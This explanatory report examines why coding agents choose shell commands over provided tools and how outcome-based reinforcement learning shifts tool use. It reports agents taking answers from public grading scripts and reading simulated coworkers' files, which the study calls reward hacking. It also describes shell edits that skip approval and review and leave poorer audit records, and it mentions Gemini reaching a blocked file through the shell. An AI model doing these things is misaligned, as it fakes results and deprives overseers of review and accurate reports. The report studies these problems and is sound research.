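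Using the shell can also make changes harder to review. The edit tool in Fan, Zhang and colleagues' harness can show the user a before-and-after comparison of the file and ask for approval before making the change. The harness can also ask for approval of a shell command, but then the user sees only the command, not its effect. In the running example, the `sed` command contains a single pattern that looks correct, but a comparison would show that it also changes the upload timeout.

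Using the shell also leaves a less clear record of the work. That harness lists every file the agent changes with the edit tool, but does not track files changed through bash. A logged edit call gives the path, the old text and the new text, while a logged shell command gives whatever the agent wrote, which may be a whole program. On APEX-Agents, the median shell call was 16 lines long when the agents also had tools. An auditor can still reconstruct what happened, but only by reading and understanding each script.

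Some safeguards avoid this weakness. Claude Code can have the operating system restrict what the agent's commands do, and Anthropic says these restrictions apply to every program a command starts, so they still apply when an agent edits with `sed`. A developer who relies on them has less reason to worry about whether the agent uses the shell or the tools it was given, although they don't replace a review of the change itself.

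### Taking answers from the evaluation files

A shell also lets an agent reach things that no tool designer meant to offer. While Mak and colleagues were developing their experiment, some agents with shell access took answers from TheAgentCompany's grading scripts, which are in a public repository. Others read the files that define the simulated coworkers instead of contacting the coworkers. Mak and colleagues call this reward hacking, and for the reported runs they blocked access to the repository and encrypted the coworkers' information.

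They don't say how often it happened, but a shortcut that only the shell makes possible will inflate the shell's score in any comparison with provided tools. Without those two fixes, the gap of more than 20 points on TheAgentCompany would have been hard to interpret.

The same thing could happen at work. Suppose a manager asks an agent to confirm a delivery date with a colleague, and the agent instead reports a date from an old file. The date may be right, but the colleague has had no chance to correct it, and the manager wrongly believes the colleague agreed to it.

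Mak and colleagues recommend bash alone where a company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules limit the agent to approved actions. That seems sensible, but isolation protects the systems outside and would not by itself have made the agent ask the colleague.

### When to call avoidance a fault

Since the shell is often a reasonable choice, a low adoption rate is not enough to show that something is wrong. It makes sense to call avoidance a fault if at least one of these is true:

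- **Worse results.** The agent makes more mistakes, succeeds less consistently or costs more than it would have with the tool.
- **A lost safeguard.** The agent's route skips a permission check, a review or a record that the tool would have provided.
- **A broken instruction.** The user or developer told the agent to use the tool.

The `sed` command is not a fault if `settings.py` has one timeout line, nobody has asked for the edit tool, and nothing important depends on using it. If the command also changes the upload timeout, the result is worse. If the company reviews changes through the edit tool, the agent has bypassed a safeguard even when it changes the right line. If the user said to make all changes with the edit tool, the agent has broken an instruction, whether or not the user had a good reason for it.

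Some of the cases from the previous section look different under this test. Claude Code broke an instruction whenever it skipped Paipuru's new tool, even when it found every file it needed. Qwen3.5-397B might have taken extra steps because it neglected its desktop tools, but its score alone doesn't show that neglecting them was a mistake.

A developer can usually tell from the harness's settings whether avoiding a tool bypassed a safeguard, and from the prompt whether it broke an instruction. It is harder to tell whether it made the results worse. Comparing runs where the agent chose the tool with runs where it didn't can mislead, because the agent may save its tools for harder tasks. A better test is to run the same tasks several times with the tool and several times with the shell, then compare success, consistency and cost. The developer should repeat the test for each new model, since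 an edit tool that helps one model could slow down its successor.

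## Why does a model choose the shell when a tool is there?

An agent might edit `settings.py` with `sed` instead of its edit tool for at least five reasons:

1. Its training made shell commands more familiar than calls to that tool.
2. One shell command can combine several operations, which saves tokens.
3. The tool failed earlier, returned an unclear error or lacked an option the agent needed.
4. The tool has an unclear name or description, or sits in a very long list.
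5. The model never compared the two routes.

Only parts of this list have experimental support. Xu and colleagues measured how much agents save by combining operations, but not whether the saving affects their choices. In a desktop experiment, Jia and colleagues showed that a longer tool list can reduce tool use, but the alternative was clicking, not a shell. Otherwise, the claim that these causes lead agents to choose the shell is mostly inferred from documentation, individual cases and comparisons that changed several things at once.

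### Models learn particular tools as well as the shell

Language models learn from scripts, manuals and forum answers full of shell commands, but this text contains no examples of a tool that a developer wrote last week. Training makes common patterns more likely, so a model could produce a `sed` command more readily than a call to a new tool. Mak and colleagues describe bash as a "native action language" that developers train leading models to use, but they offer this as background and don't test it.

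Developers also train their models on specific tools, and the two best-documented edit tools work differently:

| | Anthropic's text editor | OpenAI's `apply_patch` |
|---|---|---|
| How the model describes a change | The exact old text and the new text | A diff, which marks lines to remove and lines to add |
| The timeout edit | Old: `TIMEOUT = 30`; new: `TIMEOUT = 60` | `-TIMEOUT = 30` and `+TIMEOUT = 60` |
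| Other operations | View a file, create one, insert text at a line | Create or delete a file |

Developers normally have to give a model a schema that formally defines each tool's arguments, but they don't have to for these two tools. According to Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the schema is "built into Claude's model and can't be modified". OpenAI's *Apply Patch* tells developers to leave the schema out because the model can already construct the operations.

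The *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex, strongly recommends using OpenAI's exact version of `apply_patch` because OpenAI trained the model on that diff format. The guide says custom tools can also work but need "more tuning and experimentation".

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services found similar differences when they ran many models in one harness. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, they report that GPT models tend to edit code with `apply_patch`. Grok-4.20 did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing, but did better when they split that tool into separate operations with the same functions. They attribute such preferences to training.

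Familiarity doesn't explain why an agent would choose `sed` over a standard edit tool, because the companies provide shell tools too. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists bash next to the text editor among the tools whose schemas Anthropic defines, and OpenAI recommends its own `shell` tool alongside `apply_patch`. Familiarity better explains why agents ignore tools that a developer invented, such as Paipuru's file-connection tool. It also fits the heavy use that Xu and colleagues observed of their simple search, view and edit tools, which resemble those in many coding agents.

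An agent may also ignore an invented tool because the tool isn't very good. To check, one could give a Claude model and a GPT model Anthropic's and OpenAI's edit tools in turn, with a shell always available. If each model used the shell more when it had the other company's tool, familiarity would be the likely reason. If both used the shell more with the same tool, that tool would probably be harder to use.

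### What happens with a different edit tool

*Better Models* (Armin Ronacher, 2026) reports that newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added nonexistent fields when calling the edit tool in Pi, a third-party coding harness. The tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with an old text and a new text. The models added fields such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `cost`. In the failed calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields.

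Older Claude models and the Codex models Ronacher tested didn't do this. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the problem, but Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when he continued one user's long session. Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the failures. He presumes it stops the model from generating fields outside the schema.

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something very like it. Claude Code's edit tool takes one old text and one new text, not a list of edits, and has one optional field. He read the program's compressed code and found that it silently discards unknown fields and accepts several alternative names for the expected ones. If training used a harness that does this, a call with an invented field would still complete the edit and earn the reward, so training would not discourage the model from inventing fields.

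That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published how it trains these models. The errors may instead occur because Pi's format is harder to write. The extra fields appear just after the model finishes a long piece of code inside a nested list, where Ronacher thinks errors are especially likely. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why older models wrote the format correctly, though newer models could have become worse at nested data for some other reason.

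Pi's developers could test these explanations by changing the layout and the field names independently. If a single-edit layout removed the errors with any field names, the nesting would be the cause. If the errors disappeared only with Claude Code's layout and names, training on that tool would be the better explanation.

Either way, this isn't yet evidence of tool avoidance. Pi prompted the model to try again, and Ronacher reports that it retried rather than switching to `sed`. The case shows that a capable model can be bad at calling an unfamiliar edit tool. If the tool kept rejecting its calls, the model could start using the shell instead.

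The developer Simon Willison asks in *75 posts tagged “llm-tool-use”* whether harnesses like Pi should include several edit tools and use whichever suits the chosen model. Such a harness would make it easy to compare how often each model used the shell when given each edit tool.

### Combining operations saves tokens

An agent pays for its history repeatedly, because the harness sends the model everything so far at each step. Let *q* be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, including the instructions and tool definitions, and let *a* be the number that each step adds through the model's output and the result. The model reads *q* tokens at the first step, *q* + *a* at the second and *q* + *a*(*t* − 1) at step *t*. Over *T* steps, the total is

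input tokens = *Tq* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2

Xu and colleagues also count input tokens by adding up the prompt and the history at every call. The formula simplifies this by assuming that every step adds the same number of tokens.

Suppose the timeout agent needs twelve operations to find the setting, read the surrounding code, make the change and check it. The starting prompt has 4,000 tokens, and each operation adds 600. The agent could take twelve steps with one operation each, or four steps with three operations each:

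| | 12 single-operation steps | 4 combined steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added per step | 600 | 1,800 |
| Rereading the starting prompt | 12 × 4,000 = 48,000 | 4 × 4,000 = 16,000 |
| Rereading the history | 600 × 66 = 39,600 | 1,800 × 6 = 10,800 |
| Total input tokens | 87,600 | 26,800 |

Both versions add 7,200 tokens of new text, but the combined version uses 69% fewer input tokens because the model rereads everything less often.

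The effect is larger in long runs because the total number of tokens the model rereads from its history grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 74 steps with bash alone. It read about 2.14 million tokens per run and wrote only about 25,000.

How much an agent loses by switching to single-operation tools should therefore depend on how many operations it normally combines. Xu and colleagues' results broadly agree:

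| Model | Operations per bash step | Steps, bash only → with simple tools | Input tokens, bash only → with simple tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 1.15 | 64 → 43 | 980,000 → 662,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.40 | 56 → 59 | 950,000 → 1,141,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.50 | 74 → 80 | 2,140,000 → 2,576,000 |

The two models that combined more operations took more steps and read about 20% more tokens once they had the tools. Sonnet went from 74 steps to 80, which by the formula raises the number of tokens reread from the history by 17% and explains most of its increase. The formula predicts only 11% for Kimi, so Kimi's individual steps probably became longer too.

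Qwen's runs became cheaper, possibly because it combined so little to begin with. But the tools also prevented many of its errors, which would have shortened its runs anyway. With only three models, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Token counts also don't translate directly into money, because providers usually charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. In Mak and colleagues' simulated software company, about 92% of Opus 4.8's input tokens were cached when it had only the provided tools. GPT-5.5 used more tokens with bash and tools than with tools alone, but its estimated cost was lower ($0.60 per task against $0.66). Opus 4.8 used far fewer tokens with bash alone than with tools alone, and its cost was also much lower ($0.37 per task against $1.20).

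### Does the saving influence the choice?

A model doesn't normally have access to the cost of its run while it works, so lower cost can't directly explain why it picks the shell. Lower cost could matter indirectly if training rewarded shorter runs, or if the prompt included an instruction to be efficient. The model might also combine commands because people often write them that way.

Mak and colleagues' data provide rough evidence against the idea that agents use the shell mainly to combine operations. If that were the main reason, agents with tools would have used them for the simple jobs, and their remaining shell calls would have been more complex. But the share of shell calls that used some form of composition, such as a pipe, a loop or several lines of code, barely changed. On TheAgentCompany, it went from 94.3% with bash alone to 93.9% with tools available, and on APEX-Agents from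 96.5% to 97.2%. These shares had little room to rise, but the typical number of commands per call on TheAgentCompany fell from four to three.

Xu and colleagues' Python-only interface gives another reason to doubt that agents are minimising the number of steps they take. In one comparison, it cut Sonnet 4.5's average run from 80 steps to 55, with a similar success rate. But an agent with bash can also write and run Python programs. Of 100 Python actions that Xu and colleagues inspected, 97 had an equivalent in the bash-only set-up, and the other three were too broken to interpret. The bash-only agents could have avoided many of the extra steps but didn't, so how many operations they combined into one step seems to depend more on the interface and their habits than on the steps they could save.

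Saving steps also can't explain the simplest version of the running example. Changing one line takes one step with either `sed` or the edit tool. The shell saves a step only if the agent adds something to the same command, such as running the tests after the edit.

Developers can let an agent combine operations without a shell. In its starter prompt, OpenAI tells the model to request several files at once with parallel tool calls, so the model also rereads the history fewer times. It would be useful to test agents with an edit tool that accepts several changes and can run the tests in the same call. If they still used `sed` as often, saving steps would be an unlikely reason for choosing the shell.

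### Tools that fail or lack an option

An agent may start with the provided tool and switch to the shell when the tool doesn't work. Suppose the edit tool rejects a change to a timeout because the text to be replaced occurs twice in the file. If the tool returns only "edit failed", the agent can't tell whether the path, the text or the tool is wrong, and `sed` is an obvious next step. Once `sed` succeeds, the history contains a failed edit call and a successful shell command, which could make the agent more likely to use the shell for the next edit.

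A clearer error might keep the agent on the tool. When the text to be replaced appears more than once, Anthropic recommends a message that gives the number of matches and asks for more context. OpenAI tells developers to return a failed status and an informative message whenever a patch can't be applied. The edit tool in Gupta and colleagues' harness rejects matches that cover only part of a line and returns instructions for making the request more precise. After a successful edit, it returns a before-and-after comparison, so the agent has less need to open the file again. The harness reproduced or exceeded the published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons, but it includes other changes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of better messages.

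Sometimes the tool can't reasonably do the job. Anthropic's text editor replaces text only when it finds exactly one match, and it has no option to replace every occurrence. An agent that has to rename a setting in 40 places must make 40 separate edits, rewrite whole files or use the shell. In its starter prompt, OpenAI tells the model not to use `apply_patch` for replacing a string across a codebase, where a script is more efficient, and permits other methods when `apply_patch` "does not work well". Using the shell for these jobs is sensible, but it becomes avoidance if the agent then keeps using the shell for edits the tool could easily make.

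Agents can switch to the shell after a tool is blocked. In a security demonstration that Willison describes, Google's Gemini model couldn't open a protected file with the provided file tools, so it used a shell command. But the tools were deliberately restricted, not faulty, and one case doesn't show that agents keep using the shell afterwards.

Failures probably don't explain why agents choose the shell in general, because provided tools don't seem to fail more often. In Mak and colleagues' experiment, these were the shares of calls that reported success:

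| Benchmark | Tools only | Bash only |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 93.3% | 92.1% |
| APEX-Agents | 90.9% | 91.1% |

A tool call can report success and still return something useless, so these figures may not include some of the problems that lead an agent to avoid a tool. But errors with shell commands can also push an agent towards the tools. The weakest model in Xu and colleagues' study made far more mistakes with bash than with the simple tools, so if it learned from its errors during a run, it should have started using the tools more.

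When an agent uses `sed` after a failed edit, the failure may not be the cause. Difficult edits may be more likely both to fail in the tool and to suit the shell, so the agent might have used `sed` even without the error. A developer could test this by making the edit tool fail once in half of the runs, chosen at random, and work normally afterward. If agents made more shell edits immediately after the failure than in the other runs, that would show that errors cause them to switch. If the difference lasted for the rest of the run, it would show that agents stay with the shell even though the tool works again.

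### Unclear descriptions and long tool lists

When a developer adds a custom tool, the model has to infer what it does from its name, description and arguments. Suppose the edit tool is called `apply_change` and described as "Applies a change to a resource". Little in that name or description connects the tool with the line in `settings.py` that the timeout agent has to change. The name `edit_file` and the description "Replaces exact text in a file" would make the connection obvious. The shell needs much less explanation, because the model already learned commands like `sed` in training.

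An unclear name or description should matter most when the tool is unfamiliar, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effect of training. An agent that ignores `apply_change` might not understand the description, or might understand it but still produce the more familiar command. If the agent uses the tool more after its name and description are improved, with its function and arguments unchanged, the original wording was at least part of the problem.

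Paipuru's study doesn't settle this for the file-connection tool, because the prompt and the kind of task changed together.

In Jia and colleagues' desktop experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro may have used tools less with the full list because it had trouble picking the right one from so many similar tools. The longer prompt may instead have made the model worse at following instructions in general. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text to a short tool list would help distinguish between these explanations.

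A long list of tools doesn't always lead an agent to avoid them. Mak and colleagues' agents used the 60 tools on TheAgentCompany heavily. Tools appear to have made up a larger share of their calls on APEX-Agents, where they had 20, but the tasks were also different, and seven of those 20 tools only explain how to call another tool.

Combining several functions in one tool shortens the tool list but can cause other problems. Grok-4.20 did badly with the combined view-and-edit tool in Gupta and colleagues' harness. Anthropic's text editor also combines viewing and editing, but Anthropic builds that tool's schema into its models. Whether a combined tool confuses a model may therefore depend on whether the model has trained with one.

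Tool definitions also lengthen the prompt at every step. Anthropic's text editor adds 974 tokens for its newer models. In the twelve-step example above, that would add 11,688 input tokens, even if the agent never called the tool.

### Choosing without comparing the routes

A model writes its output one token at a time, and the basic agent loop doesn't require it to consider alternatives before it names a tool. It may reason carefully about which line to change and then write a `sed` command without considering the edit tool. Habit and recent history would then have more influence on the choice.

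The main evidence on reasoning is that the reasoning version of Fan, Li and colleagues' desktop model used tools more than the other version, but the two versions also differ in other ways, and the alternative to using a tool was clicking, not running a shell command. Gupta and colleagues argue that too little reasoning leads to redundant and badly ordered tool calls, and that too much leads a model to rely on assumptions it should have checked. They therefore encourage models to reason briefly and then act. They count shell commands as tool use, so their advice is about how much to use tools and doesn't address the choice between `sed` and an edit tool.

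More reasoning may not help if the agent isn't comparing ways of doing the work. In Xu and colleagues' study, the scratchpad changed little, and most agents ignored the hypothesis tracker or recorded only one theory in it. Neither tool prompted the agent to make that comparison.

Earlier reasoning may even make tool use worse. When Ronacher removed the model's past reasoning from the history of the Pi session, the rate of malformed edit calls halved. He doesn't explain why, and the result comes from only one session.

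An agent may also choose the shell after considering both options, particularly if it is a strong model that uses bash well. Its written reasoning might not show this, because a model can leave out things that affected its choice. A developer could test for it by having one group of agents name the provided tool that fits each operation before acting, while a second group answers an unrelated question of equal length, so that both do the same amount of extra writing. If only the first group used the shell less, the agents had probably been overlooking the tools. If agents in the first group correctly named the edit tool and still used `sed`, they had some reason other than overlooking it.

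## How does reinforcement learning create or deepen the avoidance?

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result can reduce an agent's tool use almost to zero, but it can also increase it. Which happens depends mainly on whether rollouts with the tool succeed more often than rollouts without it, and on how the training setup handles long rollouts. Once tool use is rare, training seldom samples it, so it is hard to recover. The best-documented collapse happened in an agent that answered questions about images and could reason without the tool instead of calling it. Evidence on coding agents that can choose a shell is limited and mixed.

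### How training scores a group of rollouts

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants. GRPO gives each rollout a score, called its advantage, that depends on how its reward compares with those of the group of rollouts sampled for the same task:

A = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the rewards in the group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the standard version, everything the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage, including any good steps in a failed rollout.

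Suppose the timeout agent tries to fix a harder bug in eight rollouts. In seven, it edits the code through the shell, and five of those pass the tests. In the eighth, it uses the edit tool and fails the tests. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.48.

| Rollouts | Number | Advantage of each | Combined advantage |
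|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, passed | 5 | +0.77 | +3.87 |
| Shell, failed | 2 | −1.29 | −2.58 |
| Edit tool, failed | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

The shell rollouts have a combined advantage of +1.29, and the tool rollout has −1.29. Training on this group will therefore tend to make shell edits more likely and calls to the edit tool less likely. The tool may not have caused the failure, since the agent could have misdiagnosed the bug and used the tool correctly to make the wrong change.

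If both routes succeed equally often, training doesn't steadily favor the more common one. The tool rollout is then as likely as any other to be among the five successes, so its expected advantage is (5/8 × 0.77) − (3/8 × 1.29), which comes to zero. The same is true for any number of successes, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Luck can still change the agent's habits, particularly if it rarely uses the tool, but a steady drift away from the tool needs a cause, such as tool rollouts failing more often, hitting a turn limit more often or losing out because they are longer.

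GRPO compares each rollout only with others on the same task, so task difficulty alone does not create or deepen the avoidance, even if the agent saves its tools for difficult tasks.

Some developers leave the standard deviation out of the formula. *CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) omits it when training an agent to find relevant code. In the example above, a success would then be worth +0.375 and a failure −0.625. The signs stay the same, so this change would not stop training from discouraging use of the tool.

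### Why a rare tool is hard to recover

Training can learn that a tool works better than the shell only from groups that contain both. If the agent uses the tool in a share *p* of its rollouts, the chance that a group of *n* contains no tool rollout is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Assuming the same rate of tool use on every task, that gives:

| Rollouts that use the tool | Groups of 8 with no tool rollout | Groups of 16 with no tool rollout |
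|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |

If an agent uses the tool in 2% of its attempts, about 85% of groups of eight attempts will not include the tool at all, so they provide no direct evidence about it. Larger groups are more likely to include it, but they take more compute to sample.

A group also has to contain both successes and failures for the model to learn from it. If all eight rollouts pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Groups with identical results are common in practice. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three coding harnesses, with eight rollouts per task. With the OpenHands harness, the share of groups in which all rollouts had the same result rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last, because the model solved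 more tasks every time. If half of the timeout agent's groups were like this and it used the tool in 2% of rollouts, the agent could learn something about the tool from only about 7% of groups.

An outcome reward therefore can't restore an agent's use of a tool if the tests don't measure the tool's only benefit, such as showing the user each change for approval.

Lack of practice may make recovery harder still. A model that seldom calls the edit tool gets little training in calling it well, so its occasional attempts could fail more often, which would reduce its tool use further. This is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the tool's success rate throughout a training run.

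### A visual agent that stopped using its tool

*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) documents a collapse of this kind. The researchers started with Mini-o3, a model its developers had trained to zoom in on part of an image by giving the coordinates of a box. They trained it further on 1,200 questions about spatial relationships, such as which of two objects a person is facing, with a reward that depended only on the answer. The model had no shell, but it could answer without zooming by reasoning from the whole image.

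The model used its zoom tool in about 20% of rollouts early in training and about 2% by step 80. Its accuracy on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice spatial questions, rose from 54.5% before this training to 59.2%. The researchers trained an identical model that they never allowed to zoom, and it reached 58.1%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool acted as scaffolding, so the model learned something from zooming early on and kept the benefit after it stopped zooming. A difference of 1.1 points is weak support, since two training runs can differ by that much for other reasons. Their better evidence is a second pair of runs that also encouraged varied exploration, where the model with the tool finished 5.1 points ahead.

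The collapse in zooming did not make the agent worse at the kind of question it trained on. Its accuracy on a separate test of depth perception fell slightly, from 77.6% to 76.7%. The loss of zooming may have contributed to that drop, but training on only one type of question could also have caused it.

The result extends beyond one small dataset and one tool. Tool use also collapsed when the researchers trained on 6,000 questions from another source. It also declined in a different agent that answered questions about medical images and could use several tools, including text recognition and object detection.

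How far this applies to coding agents is less certain, because they can't edit a file by reasoning alone. But in both cases the agent has an alternative that is usually good enough. If `sed` works nearly every time, the outcome reward gives the agent no more reason to keep using the edit tool than it gave Mini-o3 to keep zooming.

### Turn limits and long rollouts

Rollouts with tools often take more turns than rollouts without them. If training stops rollouts at a fixed number of turns and counts the unfinished ones as failures, tool use gets a lower success rate even when it would have worked with more turns.

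Suppose the timeout agent makes eight attempts at another bug, four by each route. The two routes are equally reliable when they finish, but two of the tool rollouts run out of turns:

| | Shell | Edit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2 | 1 |
| Failed | 2 | 1 |
| Ran out of turns | 0 | 2 |
| Combined advantage if running out counts as failure | +1.03 | −1.03 |
| Combined advantage if training ignores those rollouts | 0 | 0 |

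Counting the unfinished rollouts as failures pushes the agent towards the shell. Leaving them out, which is called masking, removes the push.

Kim and colleagues masked rollouts that ran out of turns, but tool use still collapsed. They also replaced a part of GRPO that can favour shorter outputs with a version that averages over all tokens, which didn't prevent the collapse either. They therefore think a bias against length can't be the whole cause, though they say they haven't established the full cause.

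They hypothesize that using the tool is harder to learn. The model has to choose a box, interpret the enlarged picture and combine it with what it saw before, whereas a direct answer requires none of this. If that is right, rollouts with zooming should have succeeded less often than rollouts without it on the same questions, and the advantage formula would then have trained the model to zoom less.

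Coding projects differ in how they treat rollouts that hit a limit. Du and colleagues exclude rollouts that end because of a time-out or a faulty environment, but keep those that reach the turn or token limit and score them by the tests. Excluding time-outs could mean that training reinforces the use of a slow tool less often, because rollouts that use it are more likely to time out. Sutawika and colleagues mask rollouts that use up all their turns without submitting an answer.

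Masking also removes the penalty for never finishing. In early experiments with Sutawika and colleagues' largest model, the agent often used all its turns without submitting anything, and rewards fell to nearly zero, so the researchers added a reward for finishing on exactly the last permitted turn. Masking may have contributed to the problem, but a model could also learn to use up its turns for other reasons.

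Outcome rewards don't always shorten rollouts. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands training run, the average rollout grew from 46.6 to 83.1 turns while the model improved. Extra turns can help more than they hurt when an agent learns to check its work more carefully.

### Penalties for calls in failed rollouts

Failed rollouts may also contain more tool calls than successful ones, and training penalises every call in a failed rollout. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines this effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that could run code while solving maths problems or answer by reasoning alone.

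Suppose all eight rollouts in the earlier group now use the same tool, and each contains 100 tokens of tool calls. The five successes contribute 5 × 100 × 0.77 and the three failures 3 × 100 × −1.29, so the positive and negative credit for tool calls cancel out. If the model retries failed calls, so that each unsuccessful rollout contains 200 tokens of calls, the total becomes about −387. Training then discourages tool calls overall, even though five of the eight rollouts succeeded.

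The paper proves a similar condition for a variant of GRPO that counts each turn separately. In a group with both successes and failures, the total credit for tool calls is negative exactly when failed rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones.

Two further effects made the problem worse in these experiments:

- The models were more likely to call a tool again after a call had failed, and they retried more in rollouts that ended with a wrong answer. Training then penalised the retries too, even when they worked.
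- The common practice of averaging over all tokens in a batch gives long rollouts more weight. In 73.6% of batches, this turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

However, the model kept calling the tool at a broadly stable rate. A falling share of those calls ran successfully, and the model's accuracy eventually dropped below that of a model without tools. The penalties appear to have made the calls worse before they could reduce how often the model made them. If an agent had a good alternative to the tool, worse calls could lead it to avoid the tool later, because rollouts that used the tool would succeed less often.

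When an agent has both a shell and an edit tool, the same arithmetic applies to both. The penalty falls mainly on the edit tool if the agent tends to repeat failed edit calls in rollouts that go on to fail, and mainly on the shell if the agent tries the edit tool first and turns to a long series of shell commands only when it is stuck.

### Training failures that resemble avoidance

When tool calls fall sharply during training, the model may have lost the ability to write a valid call, rather than found another way to do the work.

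In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced one such failure to control tokens, which mark where a tool call or a turn begins and ends. They trained two small Qwen models on tasks that require several tool calls in a row. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, these tokens became far too likely. Fragments of them first appeared in ordinary replies. Later, the model typically output a token that opens a tool call, followed immediately by one that ends the turn.

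The model could still use tools. It performed fairly steadily in tests with a different call format, which suggests that the collapse mostly affected its use of the format it had trained on. Training the model on good examples before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. The other model, Qwen3-1.7B, was more stable at first but sometimes collapsed even after this initial training.

Du and colleagues describe a failed training run that looks even more like avoidance. Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 18.9 turns per rollout to about one, and its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050. In a typical late rollout, it wrote shell commands in its reply but never called a tool, so the harness ran nothing. The agent had stopped acting, but someone who read only the text might think it had switched to the shell.

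In another of their runs, all 1,024 rollouts ended after one turn because the harness couldn't parse the model's tool calls. The fault was in the software, so further training or a reward for tool use would not have fixed it.

Training can also collapse while the model keeps using its tools about as often as before. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, where they trained models to answer questions with a search engine. From about step 60, the probability that the model assigned to correct responses declined, even though rewards were still rising. After about step 120, that probability fell sharply and training collapsed.

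Deng and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the penalty on good searches in failed rollouts. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failed rollouts retrieved the same documents as a search in a successful one. GRPO penalised those searches along with the wrong answers that followed. Because the successful and failed rollouts began so similarly, the penalty also made correct responses less likely. The model eventually wrote nonsense, but it had not learned to bypass its search tool.

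### Why other agents learn to call tools too often

An outcome reward can also increase tool use. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with a Python interpreter, rewarding only correct answers. The 7B model's turns with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Again, the alternative to calling the tool was reasoning without one, not running raw commands.

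They explain this by comparing what a call adds to the chance of success with what it costs. Calling the tool pays when

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / *R*) × extra cost

where *R* is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. With a pure outcome reward, λ is zero, so even a tiny improvement is enough. If each call instead cost 0.05 and a correct answer earned 1, a single call would have to raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

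Zeng and colleagues tested this by continuing training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct rollout. In later tests, the 7B model made 1.7 calls per problem instead of 5.1, while its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32B model also made far fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Many of the extra calls had therefore been unnecessary.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, found the opposite sampling problem. Standard training methods produced very few rollouts without a tool, which left little evidence about whether the model could manage without one. They forced at least two of every 16 rollouts to use no tools, and also changed the rewards and the weight of individual tokens. The resulting models made between 18% and 25% fewer calls than models trained with GRPO, with better results. It isn't clear how much of this came from the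 forced rollouts alone, but forcing a few rollouts to use a neglected tool would similarly allow training to compare results with and without it.

Tool use thus seems to rise or fall largely according to how much the tool helps with the training tasks. Running code makes difficult calculations more reliable, and in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), one model's use of code on competition maths problems rose during training from 86% of responses to more than 95%. Zooming in probably helped less with Kim and colleagues' spatial questions, many of which concern objects that are easy to see in the full image.

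The type of tool alone doesn't determine whether reinforcement learning leads to avoidance. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) also studies models that can crop and zoom, and finds that they still benefited from calling the tool after training with an outcome reward. But after training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL called it much less once it was available again. Training without a tool can evidently teach a model to ignore it, which may matter to a developer who trains a coding agent with only bash and adds an edit tool later.

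For coding, the formula suggests that an outcome reward should do little to push most of the stronger models towards either bash or the tools, since they did about as well with bash alone in the comparisons described earlier. It should push the weakest models towards the tools. These predictions are tentative because the bash-only agents in those comparisons couldn't choose between bash and the tools.

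### Do coding agents drift from tools to the shell?

No published study appears to have set out to test whether reinforcement learning moves agents from provided tools to a shell. The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who compared how their agent divided its work between tools early and late in training. They used the same starting model, the same 2,699 tasks and an outcome reward in each harness, but the results went in opposite directions:

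| Harness | Kind of action | Share early in training | Share late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Structured file tools | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Code | Inspecting files through the shell | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| OpenHands | File viewer | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| OpenHands | Inspecting files through the shell | 20.1% | 9.7% |

A shift towards the shell probably explains only a small part of the change in Claude Code. The share of file tools fell by 5.8 points, while shell inspection rose by only 0.8. Even if every additional shell inspection replaced a call to a file tool, this would account for about a seventh of the fall. The agent may also have moved some edits to the shell, which the inspection figures wouldn't include.

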